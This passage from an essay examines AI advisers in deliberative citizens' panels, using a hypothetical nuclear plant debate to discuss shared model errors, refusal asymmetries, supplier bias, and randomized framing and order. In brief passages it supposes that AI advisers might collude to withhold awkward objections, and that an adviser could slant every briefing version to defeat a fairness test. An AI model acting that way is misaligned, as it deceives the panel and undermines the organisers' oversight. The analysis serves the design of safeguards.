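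Rival advisers can make quite similar arguments. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics and compared the answers with lists of arguments written by a professional debater. Even when answers could run to 1,000 words, no model covered more than 58.4% of the arguments on average. By nearly every measure, all eight gave more prominence to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments than the lists did. This fits with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that six models from different developers had much the same effect on people's opinions.

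Developers' rules also make advisers similar. Companies train their models to refuse some requests and be cautious about others. For example, a rule against discussing attacks on power plants is sensible for a public chatbot. But in a debate about a reactor, it could prevent both advisers from explaining how well the spent fuel is protected against sabotage, a legitimate concern for the panel. Two copies of one model follow the same rules, and rival companies may have adopted similar ones.

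Advisers may also share an interest in not raising a point, as with the inflated demand forecast. The most awkward example is that members may rely too much on AI. Saying so wins neither side votes, and the companies that supply the advisers would probably prefer that nobody mentioned it. Better training data wouldn't change these incentives. AI systems might also coordinate deliberately, each holding back objections that would hurt the other.

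### When one company supplies both sides

A company whose models argue both sides can tilt the debate by deciding which positions they will argue. The most obvious way is refusal. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's tests, Google's Gemma 4 31B never answered a question about prostitution, whatever length of answer they requested. An organiser who gets a refusal at least knows that one side has no advocate, but it is harder to notice when a model argues one side weakly.

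In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues asked 11 models from nine developers to write for and against 14 subjects in 16 languages. An AI judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, and the uneven pairs favoured the case *for* 11.5 times as often as the case *against*. The models hedged more when they argued against something, and they refused requests to do so 2.86 times as often as requests to argue for it, although refusals were rare and came mostly from three models. Gender, immigration and climate change had the most uneven pairs in every model. Other AI judges found fewer uneven pairs, but these leaned the same way and were most common on the same subjects.

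On climate change, arguing "for" meant supporting environmental policies. So if the organisers describe the reactor as a climate measure, its supporters might get a more wholehearted advocate than its opponents, and using another company's AI might not help.

A supplier could also do this on purpose. Suppose it runs data centres that would buy the plant's electricity. It could favour the plant without making either adviser lie, by training its models to follow a rule against speculating about future costs. The rule sounds responsible but takes away the opponents' best argument. Having the two copies swap sides wouldn't reveal it, because both would follow it.

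Before choosing a supplier, organisers could ask each camp to list its ten strongest arguments, then check whether the system will make all of them forcefully. They could also require the supplier to disclose any subjects on which it restricts its models. The check would show whether the system refuses to make a known argument or makes it weakly, but it wouldn't reveal the supplier's influence over arguments that neither camp had thought of.

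### Finding a more independent opponent

Using models from different developers is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little about shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated when they paired models from different families (0.26 instead of 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' judgments, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

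The formula helps explain this. In the example where 12% of flaws get past both advisers, halving the correlation between their errors reduces that share to 8%, while halving each adviser's own miss rate reduces it to 5.5%. Organisers may therefore gain more by choosing advisers that miss fewer flaws than by choosing advisers that differ more from each other.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a small one were much less correlated (0.07) than those of two leading models. However, the small models were right only 66% of the time, and the leading ones 89%. On these figures, two leading models would both be wrong about 5.5% of the time, and a leading and a small model about 4.8%. That slight gain hardly justifies giving one camp a much weaker advocate.

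Adding an adviser from a second developer is still worthwhile as a check on the first. No single company's rules then govern the whole debate, and a competitor has less reason to protect the first company's interests.

Letting each camp choose and instruct its own adviser does more to reduce shared errors. A camp will quickly drop a model that refuses to make its case, and it can supply documents that aren't in any model's training data, such as the villagers' own records of flooding near the site. But the richer camp could buy a better system, both might choose the same popular model, and neither will instruct its adviser to raise a fact that hurts both. Organisers could limit the richer camp's advantage by letting the camps choose from several models of similar strength.

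Pairing an AI adviser with a human opponent is probably the best way to get different errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose a human expert misses 30% of flaws, an AI adviser misses 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.1. Both would miss about 8% of flaws, compared with 12% for the two AI advisers in the earlier example, even though the human misses more than either AI does alone. Nobody has measured this correlation for advocates, so 0.1 is only illustrative. A person can also tell the panel that it is relying too much on AI.

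But a person who spots the flaw may still lose the argument. Coaching led the elite debaters in the British experiments to make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear gain in how much they changed people's views. Organisers would need to limit the AI to the length and speed of human replies, or give the human an AI assistant. An assistant would bring back some of the blind spots that the AIs share, so the human should write down her objections before consulting it.

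Organisers could instead add a third adviser to look only for what the other two have left out. It would argue for neither side, so it would have no reason to omit a fact that hurts both. But language models are bad at this task. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that they often fail to notice missing text even in a simple test. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on notes of medical consultations. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the checkers scored it below the intact version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In a separate study it cites, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

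The checkers did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6% of the complete notes.

The medical checkers could take their list from a transcript, but no transcript contains everything that matters about a nuclear plant. The third adviser would need a list drawn from other sources, such as audits of finished reactors, questions from people outside the panel and interviews with local residents. Unlike the debate, the list is a fixed text, so a committee can vet it beforehand and add a position that the organisers' choice of sides left out. The adviser would check each item against the debate transcript and read out the missing ones before the vote. It should come from a different supplier than the two advocates. A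 person should also check its work because, judging by the medical figures, it would overlook most omissions even with a good list.

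## Can randomized framing and order cancel an adviser's influence?

A second or third adviser helps only if it detects what the first one has done. Randomized presentation doesn't depend on that detection. The organisers use a lottery to decide which version of the briefing, or of the AI adviser's instructions, each member gets, and then pool everyone's judgments. On the nuclear panel, half the members might read about the plant as a climate measure and the other half as a public debt.

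This works well against the effects of order. It works less well against frames, because their effects have no particular reason to cancel.

### What averaging removes

Suppose *T* per cent of members would support the plant if no frame influenced them, and frame *i* changes that share by *d*ᵢ points. If organisers use *k* frames equally often, the expected pooled result is

*T* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

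The frames cancel only if their effects add up to zero. Suppose true support is 49%, the climate frame adds 8 points and the debt frame takes away 2. Support is then 57% in one half of the panel and 47% in the other. The pooled result is 52%, which turns a minority into a majority even though the lottery was fair and both versions may have been accurate.

Adding participants would make this problem worse. In a panel of 100, the two frames raise the chance of a majority for the plant from about 38% to 62%, but organisers would at least know that so small a group can't settle a close question. With 10,000 participants, the frames raise that chance from about 2% to nearly 100%, because a larger sample reduces random variation but doesn't reduce the three percentage points of support that the frames added.

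Pooling is still better than letting the adviser choose one frame, since it reduces the error from eight points to three. The size of the improvement depends on the frames and the question. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated health issues. Some people saw an AI-generated summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary.

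The benefit summaries made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and the harm summaries made them less favourable by 0.27. Pooling the two groups would have brought the average almost exactly back to the control group's. But on support for related policies, the effects were +0.04 and −0.23, so the pooled average would have been about 0.09 below the control group's. That imbalance could be due to chance. Even so, organisers who had tested only attitudes would have had little reason to assume that the effects would also cancel on policy, which is what a panel usually votes on.

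Whether opposing frames cancel can also depend on how familiar the audience is with the topic. The benefit summaries changed attitudes most among people who knew little about it, while familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of the harm summaries. Two frames that cancel among engineers may therefore not cancel among people chosen by lottery.

### Nobody can observe the unframed vote

No organiser could see the 49% in the example, because every briefing has to describe the plant somehow. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, the economists Goldin and Reck (2018) work out what can be inferred from framed results without that figure. They distinguish people who would choose the same option under either frame from people who would switch.

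Suppose that everyone whose answer depends on the frame supports the plant under the climate frame and opposes it under the debt frame. The 47% who support it under the debt frame would then also support it under the climate frame, and the 43% who oppose it under the climate frame would also oppose it under the debt frame. The other 10% would change their answer with the frame. True support could be anywhere from 47% to 57%, depending on how many of that 10% really want the plant. Pooling counts half of them as supporters, although in the example only a fifth of them really want it.

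Splitting this group evenly also pulls lopsided results towards 50%. Goldin and Reck note that this can change the outcome of a referendum that requires a supermajority. Say 75% support a proposal under one wording and 55% under another. Of every 100 voters, 55 would always support it and 25 would always oppose it, so 69% of those with a stable view support it. The pooled result is 65%, which would fall short of a two-thirds requirement.

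Goldin and Reck suggest that in such a case it may be best to count only the people with stable views. That is hard to accept for a citizens' panel, because the members who follow the frame are probably those who arrived knowing least, and a mini-public is supposed to give such people a say. These members may also want different things from the others. In Goldin and Reck's data on company pensions, employees' sensitivity to the enrolment default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

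### When reversing the order works

Order is better suited to randomization than framing is, because organisers can vary it while giving every member the same content. Some American states already rotate candidates' names on ballots to offset the effect of order.

Organisers who randomize the order don't need to know whether going first or last gives an adviser more influence, which is hard to predict. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman reported two experiments in which people received competing messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together neutralised each other. When time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who processed the information more deliberately kept more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first. Their later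 paper, *Counter-Framing Effects*, also found that people motivated to form strong opinions early tended to defend them against the other side's frame.

Panel members know they will have to argue and vote, so many may form strong opinions on the first weekend. Others will mainly remember the last speaker. If organisers reverse the speaking order for half the panel, they don't need to know which group is larger.

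Whether the two halves then cancel depends on the advocates. Suppose one argues for the plant on the first weekend and the other argues against it on the last, or the reverse. Suppose also that whatever members hear first loses some of its effect before the vote. The table shows the net shift towards the plant, in points.

| Advocates | Plant's case first | Opponents' case first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
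| Each worth 10 points; the first case loses half its effect | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Plant's case worth 12, opponents' worth 8; the first case loses half its effect | −2 | +8 | +3 |
| Each worth 10; the plant's case would lose half its effect, the opponents' only a fifth | −5 | +2 | −1.5 |

With equal advocates, reversing the order works perfectly. With unequal ones, it removes the advantage of position but leaves most of the stronger advocate's lead. In the last row, the two cases are equally persuasive when members hear them, but the opponents tell a vivid story about an accident. Reversing the order can't cancel the story's advantage, because when there is a wait between both cases and the vote, members remember the story better than the plant's cost figures. The same problem arises when one advocate is better at rebuttal and so gains more from speaking second.

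Even in the first row, each member is still five points away from where an even hearing would have left them. Organisers can reduce the effect on individuals by scheduling both cases on the same afternoon, since simultaneous messages largely neutralised each other in the experiments. They can then reverse the order to offset what remains. In the Finnish mini-public on Covid-19, which swapped its experts overnight, order had no detectable effect.

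Reversing the order in half the booklets fully balances the order only when there are two positions. If organisers list five, the third is in the middle of every copy. Five versions are enough to put each position in each place once, and ten can also ensure that every position follows every other one equally often. What comes just before a position matters because a modest proposal sounds different after an extreme one.

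Members may also deliberate on several topics. In New Haven, Farrar and colleagues found that opinions on revenue sharing moved by nearly the same amount whether groups discussed it before or after airport expansion. That is fairly encouraging, because revenue sharing was unfamiliar and so a stronger test than an airport expansion that everyone has argued about for years would be. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomized trials, reports that other Deliberative Polls have also produced larger changes of opinion on less prominent issues.

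### What all the versions have in common

Randomly assigning versions of a briefing can't remove a frame that every version shares, and a shared frame is harder to notice than a missing fact. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, argues that one underlying frame can organise a whole deliberation even when participants hear plenty of arguments on both sides. The frame defines the problem and the available alternatives, and so suggests who is responsible and what the remedy might be. Suppose every version of the nuclear briefing opens with the question of how the country should meet growing demand for electricity. One version stresses climate, another debt and a third the village, but all of them assume that demand will grow.

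Barisione therefore distinguishes counterarguments, such as "The plant is too expensive a way to meet demand," from counterframes, such as "Why does demand have to grow?" Barisione wants real counterframes in the same deliberation and wants participants to be able to redefine the issue as they go. This argument is theoretical and doesn't report a measured effect, but it identifies a weakness in any set of versions written by one author, which may all share the same frame.

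If a capable adviser writes the set of frames, it can control their average effect as well as the individual frames. Five frames worth +8, +5, +2, −1 and −4 points look varied, and two of them lower support for the plant, yet on average they add two points. The adviser could also skew the average by including several versions of its favourite frame. For example, three climate frames worth +8 points each and one debt frame worth −2 average +5.5. Choosing among them by lottery would make the set look fairer without changing that average.

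Different versions of a briefing can lean the same way without anyone intending it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reported an experiment in which people read about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Some read the original text, which nearly everyone considered balanced (6.46 on a 7-point scale). Others read a version that AI systems had passed from one to another. It kept the same arguments about free speech, educational value, safety and reputation, but readers found it much less balanced and gave more weight to risk and harm. If an AI system wrote ten versions of a balanced nuclear briefing and strengthened the warnings a little in each, all ten would share the same slant.

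Organisers could instead have each camp write the same number of frames and let outsiders write some too, while the AI adviser only checks that every version contains the agreed facts. This would stop the adviser from choosing the frames' average influence, but that average might still not be zero, since one camp's frames may be more persuasive.

Organisers cannot fix that by measuring each frame's effect and weighting the frames so that the effects add up to zero, either. They would need an unframed group for comparison, and a group that had read nothing would be a poor standard for an informed panel. The weighting could also suppress the better case, as handicapping the stronger advocate could.

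### When members compare versions

So far the members have judged alone, but on a panel they discuss the issue with each other. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested how discussion changes the effect of framing. Participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform either as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Some then discussed the issue with people who had read the same version, and others discussed it in groups that included readers of both.

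Discussion eliminated the effect of the frame in groups whose members had read different versions, but did not reduce it in groups whose members had all read the same one. Organisers who use different frames should therefore mix them at every table. If they give each table a single version, for simplicity or to keep discussion orderly, the frame will probably still influence the table's members after they talk.

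Mixed discussion can free each member from her frame, whereas pooling alone only balances her against someone else. But the experiment measured the difference between readers of the two articles, which can vanish in more than one way. People may have noticed that each version was partial and thought again, or they may have persuaded each other and met somewhere in between. In the plant example, members who met halfway would all be at 52%, still on the wrong side of 50%. The framing effects were also generally short-lived, so time alone might have weakened them.

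Discussion is harder when people have different texts. When everyone has the same booklet, a member can point to a page and the others can check it. With several versions, she may quote a sentence that isn't in her neighbour's copy, and the group will spend its time working out who has been told what. Vetting is also harder, because five frames in two orders make ten booklets, and an advisory committee that took weeks over one will not read ten with the same care.

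Members may also find it harder to agree on what the disagreement is about. Farrar and colleagues measured whether deliberation helped people arrange the options along a common line, such as from least to most airport expansion. If everyone uses the same line and prefers options nearer to their favourite, majority votes can't form a cycle in which every option loses to another. Such a cycle can occur without a common line. Suppose a third of the panel ranks nuclear above wind above gas, a third ranks wind above gas above nuclear, and a third ranks gas above nuclear above wind. Nuclear then beats wind, wind beats gas and gas beats nuclear, each by two to one. Members who read separate versions about climate, debt and the village may well arrange the options along three different lines. Nobody seems to have tested whether different frames cause this, but the possibility is a reason to bring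 the versions together before the vote.

In the three online Deliberative Polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses, random assignment determined who deliberated together but did not change the text they read. The simplest extension for a panel would be to give everyone a booklet with the same facts and vary only the order of the chapters, as in South Korea, and perhaps a short introduction.

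### Measuring how much presentation matters

If support is 57% among participants given one version and 47% among those given the other, the choice of version changed support by ten points. Random assignment can measure this difference, but not how far the average of the two results, 52%, is from true support. The same two results would appear whether true support was 49%, 52% or 55%.

Randomization is therefore more useful for detecting an adviser's influence than for removing it. If support is 47% with one booklet and 57% with the other, the verdict depends on the booklet, and the organisers should report that range instead of the 52% average. They could also set a rule that if the two versions produce different majorities, everyone gets both versions and another session before voting again. They need to set this rule before the first vote, or the losing side will demand another session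 and the winning side will call the result final.

A panel is too small for this test. With 50 members per version, the difference in support has a margin of error of about 20 points. Organisers would need about 390 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. They should therefore recruit outside participants and run the test before the panel meets.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to briefing packets of seven or eight pages made from published articles about AI. Two packets covered language models and two covered recommendation systems. In each pair, one packet used language that attributes human abilities to the systems, such as saying that they "think", and the other conveyed the same content without it. The researchers excluded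 people who failed a reading test, which left 815 in the analysis.

The wording hardly affected opinions on who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, or whether it will replace workers. Organisers of a panel on AI could conclude that they don't need to spend long choosing verbs.

A finding of no effect is only useful if the test could have detected one. Hou and colleagues checked this by giving a fifth group articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and that group's opinions shifted substantially. Organisers should likewise include one openly slanted briefing in their test. If even that briefing changes nobody's opinion, the test is too weak to show that the other versions have no influence. What a briefing covered also mattered far more than how it was worded, which suggests that the choice of content is the greater danger.

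A small gap between frames can also mislead. Goldin and Reck show that a majority can choose one option under both frames and still prefer the other, if the frames push different people in opposite directions. Of 100 members, suppose 40 would always support the plant and 28 would always oppose it. Another 17 support it only under the climate frame. The other 15 support it only under the debt frame, perhaps because talk of climate policy annoys them. Support is then 57% under the climate frame and 55% under the debt frame. These results are close, but 32 members' answers depend on the frame, and if all 32 would really rather not have the plant, true support is 40%. Organisers could look for this by asking the same people under both frames, though the first answer may influence the second.

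Measuring only the gap in support can miss other effects. In *Lost Before Translation*, support for hosting the speaker was nearly the same whichever text people had read, but readers of the AI-relayed text were less confident in their position. Organisers should therefore also ask members how sure they are and how balanced the material seemed.

Goldin and Reck describe learning about the people who follow the frame by randomly varying how carefully people decide. Suppose organisers give some of the outside participants an extra hour, and support under the two frames changes from 57% and 47% to 50% and 48%. The share who follow the frame has fallen from ten in 100 to two. Of the eight who stopped following it, one now supports the plant under both frames and seven oppose it. True support must be between 48% and 50%, so the pooled 52% was too high. The calculation assumes that the extra hour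 made people less sensitive to the frame without changing what they wanted. That is plausible if they spend the hour rereading, but less so if they spend it talking with a persuasive adviser.

An adviser informed of the test could also defeat it by slanting every version the same way, which would keep the gap between versions small but leave the slant in place. Organisers should therefore compare versions by different authors, and treat agreement between versions from one source as weak evidence of neutrality.

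### Consent and unequal information

Researchers who randomly give people different information normally ask for their consent first. In the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants read in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model, and the researchers debriefed them at the end. A university ethics board approved Hou and colleagues' study, and the participants agreed to let the researchers use their anonymous answers.

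A panel can follow the same steps but has to debrief its members earlier. In an experiment, researchers can debrief people after their last answer because nothing depends on it. Panel members vote on a real plant, so they have to learn about the other versions before they vote. The villagers near the site have not consented to any of this, although the result affects them most.

How much inequality is acceptable depends on what varies. Two members who read the same chapters in a different order still get the same information. If one reads about emissions and the other about debt, each lacks something the other knows. A lottery gives them an equal chance of getting either version, but it doesn't inform the member who never heard about the debt. She could reasonably object that the organisers deliberately withheld information from her to balance the average across members.

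Members who question an AI adviser privately already get unequal information, and if the adviser remembers earlier conversations, the differences may depend on each member's politics. Randomizing what members hear at least keeps it from depending on what they already believe. That is a good reason to randomly vary the order in which an adviser presents benefits and risks, but it doesn't justify withholding either.

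Most of the objection disappears if the inequality is temporary. Organisers could tell members at the start that several versions exist, give each member one at random, and collect private answers. They would then hand out all the versions, let mixed tables discuss them, and hold the vote. Members' first version may still influence them, particularly those who form strong opinions early, but random assignment spreads that influence across the panel. Organisers could use the first answers to see how much the presentation mattered, and all members would have the same information when they voted.

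Telling members about the versions will make some of them warier, so the first answers may understate how much the frames affect unsuspecting readers, but secrecy would be worse. Barisione points out that governments convene deliberations largely to gain legitimacy for their decisions, and that this legitimacy depends on a fair procedure. If opponents discovered after a vote for the plant that half the members had secretly received a booklet presenting it as a climate measure, they would have good reason to reject the result, even if the other half had received one about debt. Organisers should therefore publish the plan, including how the lottery works, before the first weekend, and every version before the vote.
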